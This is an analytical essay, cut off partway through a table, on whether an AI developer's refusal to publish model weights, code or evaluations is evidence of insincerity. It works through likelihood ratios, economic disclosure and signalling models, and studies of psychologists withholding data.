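# Using openness demands as a test of whether an AI developer is sincere

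## What is demanded, and what it is meant to prove

Companies that build artificial intelligence say they care about safety, open science or the good of humanity, but outsiders have few ways to check. One popular test assumes that a developer with good intentions would make its models, code or research public, and that refusing to do so shows its intentions are not good. A critic who makes an *openness demand* wants the developer to publish the item and also treats its response as evidence of its motives.

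An early example dates from 2019, when OpenAI declined to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Hugh Zhang thanked the laboratory for raising the question of misuse but argued that withholding the model was unnecessary, and warned that without published code nobody can catch researchers who lie. Later critics were blunter. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did not sign a July 2026 industry letter supporting open-weight models, the investor Bill Gurley attributed its reluctance to its economic strategy, The Next Web reported.

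The argument is that a sincere developer would publish, this developer has not published, and therefore this developer is not sincere. Anyone can check whether a developer has published. The problem is the first premise, because whether a sincere developer would publish depends on the item and on what the developer originally claimed.

### What a developer can publish

Much of the dispute concerns *weights*, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Training, the process of adjusting those numbers, costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending for free and can run the model without sending data to anyone, study its inner workings, retrain it for a new purpose (*fine-tuning*) and share copies. They can also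 remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A file of weights is useless by itself. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) therefore counts a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units a model processes), a full description of the model's architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

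Nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and training data, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. The code and data also let outsiders investigate where a model's behaviour came from. The non-profit institute Ai2 publishes both for its Olmo models, along with *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Other researchers checked whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it actually relies on. With Olmicro, a set of small models that Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, researchers can go back to a checkpoint and continue the training with a different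 recipe.

The effect of publishing research depends on its subject. A paper on capabilities, such as a cheaper way to train models, helps its readers build stronger models. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open partly because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak. Anyone who had those algorithms could then have become a frontier laboratory. He thinks today's weights give the holder a model to use but not the means to improve on it. A paper on safety, such as a method for detecting when a model deceives its users, lets rival developers adopt the method and critics look for its flaws.

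Openness demands also cover evaluation results and internal policies. Evaluation results, including those from tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, let outsiders compare a developer's assurances with its measurements, though readers who cannot rerun the tests have to take the numbers on trust. Internal policies, such as the thresholds at which a company promises to halt a release, let outsiders hold the company to its own rules. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had released the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Outsiders could use the models but lacked the assessment that would have helped them judge the company's care.

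### Open-weight, closed and fully open models

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes its data and training code. A current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot first offered the model through its own applications, then posted the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Not everyone who downloads it can use it, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

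A *closed model* is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's own service. Claude Fable 5.2 is closed because Anthropic keeps the weights, and customers send it requests and pay by the amount of text. The developer of a closed model can still give some outsiders more access than others. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the same underlying model also exists as Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards and which organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use.

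A *fully open model* comes with its weights, training data and code, free of restrictions on use. The Swiss AI Initiative, for example, publishes the weights, training data, code and methods for *Apertus*, which reached version 1.5 in 2026.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what most of them offer. The Open Source Initiative's widely cited definition of open-source AI requires "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, though not the full data itself (Smith, Patel and colleagues, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, 2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied even this information.

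These labels apply to models, and a developer may be more or less open in other ways. It may keep its model closed but publish its safety research, test results and policies, or release the model's weights and publish none of these.

### Sincerity, and sincerity about what

*Sincerity* is the match between the motives a developer professes and those that govern its decisions. Companies always have mixed motives, so a developer can want revenue and still be sincere about safety. It is insincere if it claims to put safety first but chooses revenue whenever the two conflict.

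Sincerity is different from competence and from being right, though it is easily confused with both. A developer can care a great deal about safety and still run careless tests. OpenAI could have believed in good faith that GPT-2 was dangerous and been mistaken. Zhang saw the matter roughly this way, commending the laboratory's "deliberate thought" while rejecting its conclusion. Showing that a developer was wrong to withhold a model therefore does not show that the developer was insincere.

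Trustworthiness is broader still, because it concerns whether other people have good grounds to rely on the developer. They usually need evidence of competence as well as sincerity, and some assurance that the motives will last, since a board can replace a well-meaning chief executive. People can also reasonably rely on a company whose motives they doubt if inspectors watch it closely enough.

A developer may also be sincere in some of its claims and not in others. It may claim to care about safety, to favour openness, or to serve the public, and a refusal to publish bears differently on each.

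The damage is most direct when the developer has professed openness. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* is subtitled "Advancing Open Intelligence", and readers could fairly have held that phrase against the company if it had kept the model's weights to itself. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, made this kind of argument in *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness*, after OpenAI appeared to threaten users with bans for probing the reasoning of its o1 model. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, has taken a similar complaint to court.

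Even here, the wording of the promise matters. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Someone who holds that view can withhold a dangerous model without breaking a promise. Smith and colleagues ran a workshop on openness with participants from several sectors and found a tension between those who treated openness as an end in itself and those who treated it as a means. A developer that claims to value openness as an end has to explain every refusal to publish, while one that values it for its results has to explain a refusal only when publishing would have brought those results.

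Refusing a demand for openness can be a sign that a developer does care about safety. If releasing a model's weights would help criminals break into hospitals' computers, a developer that cares about the patients would withhold the weights. A critic who then cites the refusal as proof of indifference to safety is citing what a concerned developer would do. This applies to weights and some research, but much less to a company's policies or to a summary of test results from which an attacker would learn little.

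The claim to serve the public falls somewhere between, because the public gains from access and loses from misuse. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly become its user's property. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, goes further, warning that restrictions in the name of safety could leave the most powerful technology to groups rich enough to train models or unscrupulous enough to steal them. If that is correct, a developer that withholds its weights may well be failing the public. But withholding them shows insincerity only if the developer believes that release would do more good than harm.

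### The case for the test

People who treat publication as a test of sincerity have good reasons, beginning with the developer's financial interest. Keeping a model closed protects the income from it. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (units of text) that a customer sends to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million that the model produces, and it would struggle to hold those prices if competitors could run the same weights on their own machines. Whenever such a company cites safety in refusing to publish, it also has a commercial reason to refuse. Outsiders who hear only about safety can reasonably wonder whether it is the real reason, and they can't see the material that might settle the question.

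Publishing a model's weights also lets outside researchers check whether the model behaves as its developer claims, as Tse and colleagues note. Ai2 sums up the principle as "Trust requires open evidence". A developer that knows its claims are false has more to fear from this scrutiny than one that believes them, so willingness to accept it should be some evidence of sincerity.

Finally, a developer that releases a model's weights gives up control of them permanently. A company can abandon a promise of low prices or wide access when its owners or fortunes change, but it cannot take back weights that other people have downloaded. If a developer says it wants to share power and then releases its weights, that part of the sharing no longer depends on its future goodwill.

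### The basic objection

A developer that believes publication is dangerous will refuse *because* it is sincere. Permanence makes a release persuasive as a gesture, but it is also this developer's main reason to hold back. If a closed model turns out to be easy to misuse, its maker can fix it for every user at once. The maker of an open-weight model can offer a fixed version, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the maker cannot ensure that anyone adopts it. Once someone has removed the safeguards from one copy, they can distribute the altered version to everyone else.

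Zhang accepted the principle behind this objection. He granted in his essay that sufficiently dangerous, physically destructive technologies should never be easy to obtain, and suggested that a short delay before release may suit some others. He complained that GPT-2 did not belong in the first group. Many disputes between those who demand publication and those who refuse it are likewise about how much harm a release would do, and proof that either side is sincere would not settle them.

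Concern for safety can also favour release. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers the question from the perspective of someone worried about AI systems escaping human control. It says that open weights help researchers outside the companies work on safety and make society more aware of what AI can do, but that the costs of release grow with the model's capability. Two developers with identical motives could weigh these benefits and costs differently, so that one published its weights and the other refused.

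Self-interest can motivate openness as well as secrecy. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI listed brand, recruiting and attracting outside developers among companies' reasons for releasing weights. A company that cared only about those benefits might still release its weights.

Still, the objection applies only to items whose publication could do harm, and developers sometimes use it to justify withholding more than that. A company that cites danger as its reason for withholding its weights should give a separate reason for keeping secret its policy for deciding what is dangerous. Outsiders also cannot observe whether a company believes the danger is real, and a company that wants only to protect its prices can claim the same fear.

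## How much a release or a refusal should change an observer's mind

A developer's decision to publish a model, or its refusal to, is evidence about its sincerity only to the extent that sincere and insincere developers behave differently in the same situation. If both kinds publish equally often, learning that a developer has published should not change an observer's mind about its sincerity.

Statisticians measure how much an act should change an observer's mind with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the act if the developer is sincere divided by its probability if the developer is not. A ratio above 1 favours sincerity, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The observer states their initial opinion as odds, then multiplies those odds by the ratio to get the new odds. For example, a 50% chance of sincerity is odds of 1 to 1, and a ratio of 2 raises that to 2 to 1, or about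 67%.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims to put safety first, and an observer thinks the claim is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. The percentages below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often each kind of developer publishes.

The critics' test works as they suppose for a model with a low *publication hazard*, meaning that its release would do little harm to third parties. Suppose sincere developers release such models 80% of the time, because they see benefits for outside researchers and little danger, while insincere developers release them 40% of the time, when they expect the publicity to be worth more than the lost sales. The likelihood ratio for a release is then 80 divided by 40, or 2, which raises the observer's estimate that the developer is sincere from 50% to 67%. For a refusal the ratio is 20 divided by 60, or one third, which lowers the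 estimate from 50% to 25%.

Now suppose the hazard is high. Sincere developers release only 10% of the time, but insincere ones still release 40% of the time because they give no weight to the harm, which would fall on other people. A release now has a likelihood ratio of 10 to 40, or 0.25, and lowers the estimated probability that the developer is sincere from 50% to 20%. A refusal has a ratio of 90 to 60, or 1.5, and raises that probability from 50% to 60%.

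| Hazard, as the developer sees it | Sincere developers release | Insincere developers release | Estimate after a release | Estimate after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| High | 10% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Unknown to the observer (even odds) | 45% | 40% | 53% | 48% |

A sincere developer acts on how dangerous it believes a release would be, even if it is wrong, and observers often can't tell what it believes. If they think the table's two cases are equally likely, they should expect a sincere developer to release 45% of the time, the average of 80% and 10%, compared with 40% for an insincere one. A release then moves the estimate of sincerity only to about 53%, and a refusal only to about 48%. People who argue over whether a refusal proves bad faith may agree about how sincere developers behave in each case but disagree about which row of the table applies.

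An observer's estimates of a developer's sincerity after a release and after a refusal, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the estimate the observer started with. In the low-hazard case, where 60% of developers release and 40% refuse, that average is the initial 50%. So a critic who dismisses a release as mere marketing, and would think no better of the developer for it, has no grounds for thinking worse of a developer that refuses.

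Two observers can agree on the likelihood ratio and still disagree widely about whether the developer is sincere. After a release with a ratio of 2, an observer who began at 10% should move to 18%, and one who began at 90% should move to 95%. Further releases would bring them closer together only if each one is new evidence. Five independent releases with a ratio of 2 would take an observer from 50% to 97%. But if the developer decided once to publish everything it made that year, the observer should count the five releases roughly as one.

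### Two motives for the same refusal

In the example, insincere developers refuse 60% of the time whatever the hazard, but they would refuse more often if the model were very profitable. Suppose a dangerous model earns so much that they keep it closed 90% of the time, as often as sincere developers do. The likelihood ratio for a refusal is then 1, so the observer's probability that the developer is sincere should stay at 50%, even if the observer knows exactly how dangerous the model is.

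A company can have commercial reasons for silence even if it has nothing shameful to hide. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, a 1986 paper on what managers choose to reveal, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. A leading model's weights fit that definition whether the model is dangerous or harmless. Bill Gurley attributed Anthropic's reluctance to sign the open-weights letter to economic strategy. That would explain the refusal, but so would fear of misuse, and an observer can't tell which from the missing signature alone.

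A developer often refuses to release a model both because the model is dangerous and because a release would lose it sales. It is sincere in citing the danger if the danger alone would have made it refuse, even if the money would have too. If it would have released the dangerous model with no sales at stake, it is insincere, even if everything it says about the danger is true. Outsiders can't tell which is the case from the refusal alone.

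To tell safety motives from commercial ones, an observer needs decisions where the two favor different choices. A company has no commercial reason to withhold an old model that nobody pays for any more, but it has a safety reason if the model still contains dangerous information. A detailed account of how a company made its model cheaper to run may be valuable to rivals and pose no danger to the public. If the company cites safety for withholding that account, its stated reason does not fit. Each case needs its own likelihood ratio, though, and an observer can rarely be sure that the hazard or the commercial value is zero.

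### The argument from silence

Some economists' models support a much harsher reading of refusals: observers should treat silence as bad news almost automatically. Sanford Grossman argued this in a 1981 paper on warranties and product quality, as did Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), where buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

Kevin C. Smith of Stanford University uses students' grades to explain what economists call *unravelling* (Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*). Imagine students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Each can show an employer a genuine transcript, at no cost, or say nothing. Suppose that at first only students with 3.8 or more show theirs. The employer should then assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, which is 2.9. Every silent student above 2.9 would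 now do better by showing a transcript, so they all do. That lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 then have a reason to show theirs. The process continues until the employer assumes that a silent student has the lowest possible average. In Smith's version of the model, full disclosure is the only stable outcome.

Applied to AI companies, the argument would be that developers with good safety results publish them, and developers with middling results do too, so that nobody assumes theirs are bad. Outsiders could then assume the worst of any developer that stays silent, without knowing anything about its character.

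But this holds only if the developer has the information and outsiders know that it does. Outsiders must also be able to trust what the developer discloses and draw the right conclusion when it discloses nothing, and the act of disclosing must not itself burden the developer.

The first condition often fails for safety tests, because a company may never have run them. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some managers have nothing to report and cannot prove it, managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Smith's lecture gives the general formula. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and half of all managers are uninformed, informed managers stay silent whenever their result is below about 0.41. Observers who see no disclosure should then also estimate quality at about 0.41, only a little below the overall average of 0.5. If only a fifth of managers are uninformed, the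 threshold falls to about 0.31. The same problem arises with the missing safety assessments of Meta's open-weight models. Outsiders could not tell whether Meta had made an assessment and kept it private or had never made one. Either could be a fault, but only the first would mean Meta had concealed a result.

Weights are different because a company that sells access to a model obviously has them. Smith makes a similar distinction for ordinary firms, arguing that when managers clearly have the information, a cost of disclosure is the more likely reason for their silence.

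### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added such a cost to the argument. In his model, a manager compares the value of disclosing, minus the cost, with the value that observers assign to silence. The manager discloses only if quality is above a threshold, as summarised in Zhu (2015), *Discretionary Disclosure*.

A small example shows where the threshold lies. Let quality be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let disclosure cost 0.2. Call the threshold *T*. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way. If it discloses, observers value it at *T* and it pays the cost, so it keeps *T* − 0.2. If it stays silent, observers value it at the average of all the silent developers, which is *T*/2. Setting the two equal gives

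*T* − 0.2 = *T*/2, and so *T* = 0.4.

Every developer with quality below 0.4 stays silent. A developer at 0.3 would keep only 0.1 after disclosing but gets 0.2 by staying silent. One at 0.5 would keep 0.3 after disclosing, so it discloses. The unravelling therefore stops partway, with 40% of developers silent. Observers should still take silence as bad news, since silent developers average 0.2 and the whole population averages 0.5, but they can't assume that a silent developer has the lowest possible quality. The inference weakens further if developers lose more by disclosing. Once that loss reaches 0.5, nobody discloses and silence carries no information.

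Smith argues that disclosure does not raise the average valuation, because observers who reason correctly are right on average whether or not firms disclose. Firms that pay to disclose therefore lose the money, and they would do better to commit in advance never to disclose. If an AI company adopted a fixed rule against publishing weights before it knew how any of its models would turn out, observers could infer nothing specific to one model from the company's silence about it. They could draw conclusions only from the company's choice of the rule.

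Silence can even conceal good news. Smith's lecture covers firms whose disclosures also reach their competitors. If the news would help those competitors, as evidence of strong demand for a common product would, a firm may prefer to keep it quiet. A developer that has found a much cheaper way to train models is in a similar position, and an observer would be wrong to take its silence as a sign of weakness.

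### When the cost is harm to others

Verrecchia's model assumes that the cost of disclosure is the same for everyone, and Smith notes that critics commonly object to this. The objection is serious for dangerous models because the harm from releasing them falls on other people, and a developer feels that harm only to the extent that it cares about them.

Let the scale from 0 to 1 now measure that care. Suppose publishing a dangerous model is worth 0.2 to any developer, in publicity and recruits, and the expected harm subtracts half the developer's level of care from that value. A developer at 0.4 is then indifferent, because half of 0.4 is 0.2. Developers who care less than that publish, and their average care is 0.2, while the rest refuse and average 0.7. The dividing line is at 0.4 again, but this time the developers who refuse are the better ones. An act with a downside counts in favour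 of those who perform it only if the downside is greater for the insincere than for the sincere, and here it is greater for the sincere.

These numbers, like the earlier ones, are illustrative, and they leave out commercial secrecy. A developer that cares about nobody but earns a lot from its closed model will also refuse. Since both conscientious developers and those protecting their profits refuse, a refusal could be evidence for or against a developer's sincerity, depending on how many of each there are.

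Openness demands can change who publishes. Suppose the public treats every refusal as proof of bad faith, and a developer that refuses loses more than 0.3 in customers and standing. Publishing is now worth more than 0.5 to each developer. Even the most caring developer gives the harm a weight of no more than 0.5, so all of them publish. A release then gives observers no evidence about which developers care, and the harm still happens. If the harm were graver, the most conscientious developers would still refuse and would lose reputation as a result.

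Outsiders usually have to guess at a developer's disclosure costs as well as its motives. Bird (2018), in *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs*, modelled firms that make disclosure decisions over time while observers are unsure what disclosure costs them. In the model, concern for the future makes low-cost firms more likely to disclose and high-cost firms less likely. This widens the difference in behaviour between them compared with a single decision, so a developer's record may reveal more about its costs than any one refusal. The record may not show whether those costs fall on the public or on the developer's own revenue.

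### Do people read silence correctly?

Unravelling depends on observers being suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed about each other, to distinguish mistaken beliefs from careless choices.

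Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who stayed silent were therefore exploiting the receivers' mistake, and unravelling was incomplete even though the game was simple.

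This partly supports critics of AI companies. Where disclosure is easy and harmless, as with a company's rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, the public may well trust silence too much. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". That advice suits cases like the one in the laboratory, but it would mislead people about dangerous model weights, which a developer may withhold because releasing them would hurt somebody.

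Forcing people to disclose did not solve the problem either. In a later experiment, reported in *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) required senders to report their information truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. The senders chose complex reports more than half the time and earned more by doing so. A developer could likewise satisfy the wording of an openness demand with documents that few readers can follow.

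### Did psychologists who withheld data have weaker results?

Outside the laboratory, the closest evidence comes from scientists' responses to requests for their data. In 2005 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues requested the data from 141 papers in four American Psychological Association journals for reanalysis. All the authors had signed a statement agreeing to share data for such checks, yet 73% did not share theirs.

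Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011), in *Willingness to Share Research Data Is Related to the Strength of the Evidence*, then asked whether the withheld data belonged to weaker papers. They couldn't inspect those data, so they examined the published statistics of 49 papers from two of the journals. Researchers had shared the data for 21 papers. Of the requests for the other 28, 13 were never answered, three were refused because the data were lost or the researchers lacked the time, and 12 were met with promises to send the data later that were still unfulfilled six years on.

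The 49 papers reported 1,148 results as statistically significant, which in psychology usually means a *p*-value below 0.05. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect, so a smaller one is stronger evidence of an effect. Wicherts and colleagues recalculated each *p*-value from the other figures in the paper and found 49 that did not match. Authors who had withheld data reported only about half of the results but 36 of the 49 mismatches. Ten results, spread over seven papers, were not significant on recalculation. None of those seven papers' authors had shared data.

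The papers without shared data also had weaker evidence. Their average *p*-value was 0.0124, compared with 0.0079 in papers with shared data. Results with *p*-values between 0.03 and 0.05, which only just count as significant, made up 16.7% of results in the first group and 9.1% in the second.

All seven papers with an error about significance came from authors who withheld data, as did 21 of the 42 papers without one. Withholding was therefore twice as common among papers with an error, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. For a reader of these journals, learning that an author had withheld data would have raised the chance of such an error from 14% to 25%. That was reason to be more suspicious, but far too little to conclude that the paper was wrong.

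The figures don't show why the authors withheld their data. They may have feared exposure, but Wicherts and colleagues offered another explanation, which is that careful researchers make fewer errors and also keep their data in good order, so they can easily send it. In that case, withholding would be a sign of carelessness rather than bad faith. The same doubt applies to a developer that fails to produce its test results.

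Later researchers have not confirmed the link with errors. Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues, including Wicherts, ran three larger studies in *Journal Data Sharing Policies and Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Psychology* (2017). One compared two similar journals on decision making and found mismatched results slightly *more* often in articles with open data (10.7% against 8.8%). Another covered about 4,000 articles from PLOS and Frontiers and found a small difference in the same direction (13.7% against 12.9%). Neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies looked at publicly posted data, though, and an author may feel more exposed when a stranger asks for the data to reanalyse it.

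*Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* (Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2023) followed the original design more closely. The team first reproduced the 2011 results from the original data. They then used software to check 3,175 results in 286 papers from 2012 whose authors had received a similar request, and reviewed the flagged errors by hand. Authors had shared data for 38% of the papers. Papers with shared data had 17% fewer errors, compared with 56% fewer in the original study, and the new difference could easily have been due to chance. The team also ran 96 versions of the analysis, varying reasonable choices of method, and only seven produced a statistically significant link.

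For errors about significance, the likelihood ratio fell to about 1.08. Authors had withheld data for 14 of the 21 papers with such an error (67%) and for 164 of the 265 without one (62%). A refusal would therefore raise the estimated chance of such an error only from 7.3% to 7.9%. The journals and the method of detecting errors differed from those in the original study, so the 2011 result may have been true of its own sample, but it has little support as a general rule about people who withhold data. Both later studies looked at reporting errors and did not retest the finding about weaker evidence.

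In the original study, Wicherts and colleagues chose the two journals partly because no author in them had declined to share data on grounds of ownership, ethics or an unfinished project. This in effect excluded the people with the most respectable reasons to refuse. Even if the result had held up everywhere, it would apply best to a developer with no such reason, and AI developers who refuse to publish weights nearly always cite one.

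Withholding can also leave a claim unchecked without making it less likely to be true. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in Nature in 2026, covered 600 papers from 62 journals, only 24% of which had available data. Independent analysts precisely reproduced 77% of the papers whose authors had shared both data and code, but only about 11% of those whose datasets they had to rebuild from the original source. Some of that gap surely comes from how hard it is to rebuild a dataset. WesternU's summary of the study, *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, cautions that a lack of shared data "does not mean a finding is wrong".

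Finally, refusals are sometimes too common to distinguish the insincere from the sincere. *Assessing computational reproducibility in Behavior Research Methods* cites an analysis of 1,792 manuscripts whose authors had stated in print that they would share their data. Only 122 (6.8%) did so when asked. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of these authors had something to hide and all of that half refused. Then about 86% of those with nothing to hide also refused, so a refusal should raise an observer's estimate that an author is hiding something only from 50% to about 54%. Compliance would be far more informative, since in this example everyone who complied had nothing to hide. Likewise, if nearly every company with a profitable leading model keeps its weights private, a refusal to release them is weak evidence that a particular company is insincere.

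## When a costly act separates sincere developers from insincere ones

Giving away a profitable model is evidence that a developer is sincere only if doing so hurts insincere developers more than sincere ones. Economists call such an act a *costly signal*, meaning one that reveals a hidden trait because it costs those who lack the trait more than those who have it. Many people take the money a company loses by releasing its model as proof that the company means what it says, but the loss alone doesn't show this.

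### Spence's condition

The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants will be but can see how much schooling they have. In his main example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Schooling makes nobody more productive, but an amount *y* of it costs the less productive applicants *y* in money, time and effort, and the more productive ones only *y*/2.

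Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *k* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, so that meeting the requirement raises an applicant's pay by 1. Meeting it costs the less productive applicants *k*, so they will not do it if *k* > 1. It costs the more productive applicants *k*/2, so they will do it if *k*/2 < 1, or *k* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly.

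This works only because schooling costs the less productive applicants more. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would make the same decision, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma, however hard it was to earn. Making a signal more costly doesn't improve it if it already works. Raising the schooling requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts the applicants no better and leaves the productive ones worse off.

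Unequal costs are necessary for a signal to separate the two groups, but Spence showed that they are not sufficient. If schools offered only one unit of schooling or three, neither amount would work as a signal. One unit would not keep out the less productive applicants, and three would cost the more productive ones 1.5 for a gain of 1.

A signal can also become uninformative because everyone sends it. Suppose half the applicants are of each kind, and the employer assumes that anyone without schooling is unproductive. If everyone gets schooling, the employer cannot tell the two kinds apart and pays them all the average, 1.5. An applicant without schooling would be paid only 1, so even the less productive get schooling as long as it costs them less than 0.5. Publication could likewise fail to separate sincere developers from insincere ones if the public punished every refusal so heavily that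 both kinds published.

### A model of the decision to release

To apply Spence's condition to AI, suppose that releasing a model's weights costs a developer

*m* × *R* + *w* × *H*,

where *R* is the revenue it would lose and *H* is the harm to other people that it expects. The numbers *m* and *w* measure how much the developer cares about profit and about that harm. Every figure in this model is an illustration, not an estimate.

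Let the lost revenue be 10. A developer that sincerely puts the public's safety first has *m* = 0.4 and *w* = 1, so it minds losing money but minds harming people more. An insincere developer, which claims the same concern but acts only for profit, has *m* = 1 and *w* = 0. Releasing the model also brings a reward, such as praise, recruits or goodwill from regulators. A developer releases the model if this reward outweighs the lost revenue and any harm to people, given how much it minds each.

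If the expected harm is 2, release costs the sincere developer 4 + 2 = 6 and the insincere one 10. With a reward of 8, only the sincere developer releases. Critics who treat openness as a test of character are thinking of cases like this.

If the expected harm is 12, release costs the sincere developer 4 + 12 = 16, but it still costs the insincere one 10 because that developer does not care about the harm. A reward of 13 now persuades only the insincere developer to release. Outsiders see the same sacrifice of revenue as before, but now the insincere developer is making it.

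The general condition follows from comparing the two costs. Using *s* for the sincere developer and *i* for the insincere one, release is cheaper for the sincere developer when

*m*ₛ*R* + *w*ₛ*H* < *m*ᵢ*R* + *w*ᵢ*H*.

Collecting the terms gives (*w*ₛ − *w*ᵢ)*H* < (*m*ᵢ − *m*ₛ)*R*. If the sincere developer cares more about harm, so that *w*ₛ is greater than *w*ᵢ, this becomes

*H*/*R* < (*m*ᵢ − *m*ₛ)/(*w*ₛ − *w*ᵢ).

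With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.6, so a release can be evidence of sincerity only if the expected harm is less than 0.6 times the lost revenue. If the expected harm is exactly 6, both developers face a cost of 10, so no reward can separate them.

Whether releasing a model is a good sign about its developer therefore depends on the ratio of harm to lost revenue. A more capable model usually earns more and can do more damage. If the damage grows faster than the earnings, release goes from a good sign to a bad one as models become more capable, even though the developer gives up more money.

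The critics' test works only if insincere developers are greedier than sincere ones as well as less concerned about harm. If they differ only in their concern about harm, *m*ᵢ equals *m*ₛ and the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so releasing a model with any expected harm is always worse for the sincere developer than for the insincere one. Competition could make *m*ᵢ and *m*ₛ equal by forcing every company to watch its revenue equally closely.

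Spence noted that a signal may be informative for some kinds of job and not for others. A release can likewise support one claim about a developer and count against another. For example, a developer might believe in openness, care little about money and give no thought to misuse (*m* = 0.4, *w* = 0). Release would then cost it 4 however dangerous the model is. If it releases a model with an expected harm of 12 for a reward of 5, observers can infer that it cares less about revenue than a purely commercial developer does, but not that it cares about safety.

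### Developers with little revenue to lose

Outsiders rarely know how large the reward is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. In the case with a harm of 2, the sincere developer releases whenever the reward exceeds 6, which is 70% of the time, and the insincere one releases 50% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a release is 1.4. The same calculation for other cases gives the following results.

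| Lost revenue | Expected harm | Cost to a sincere developer | Cost to an insincere developer | Likelihood ratio for a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.02 |

In the last row, releasing the model would lose the developer a tenth as much revenue and cause a tenth as much expected harm as in the first row. The ratio of harm to revenue is unchanged, so sincere developers still lose less by releasing than insincere ones do. But both losses are so small that almost any reward for releasing outweighs them. Sincere developers release 97% of the time and insincere ones 95%, so an observer who thought a developer was 50% likely to be sincere should raise that estimate only to about 50.5% after seeing a release.

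A start-up with few customers is in this position, as is a company that earns its money from something other than its models. Their releases may be sincere, but other evidence is needed to show it. A refusal by such a developer is more informative. In the last row, 3% of sincere developers and 5% of insincere ones refuse, so a refusal lowers the estimate of sincerity from 50% to about 38%, as in the first row.

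Some companies gain more business from a release than they lose, so *R* is negative for them. Among them, the developer that cares most about money is the most eager to publish, and it would do so even without public praise.

The problem Spence identified when schooling comes in fixed units also arises here. Suppose a company could release either the small model in the last row or the large one in the first, and that either would bring a reward of 5. Both kinds of developer would release only the small model. Observers would learn nothing about which developers are sincere, even though each release costs a sincere developer less than an insincere one.

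### Four kinds of cost

Scholars of international relations study the same problem because governments have reasons to bluff. In a 2020 article on war threats, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Kai Quek sorted the costs of signals into four kinds, according to when the sender incurs them and whether keeping its word changes them. Political scientists had previously worked with only two, sunk costs and tied hands.

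| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | Example between countries | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the time of the signal | None | Building a base to defend an ally | Staff time spent preparing a release |
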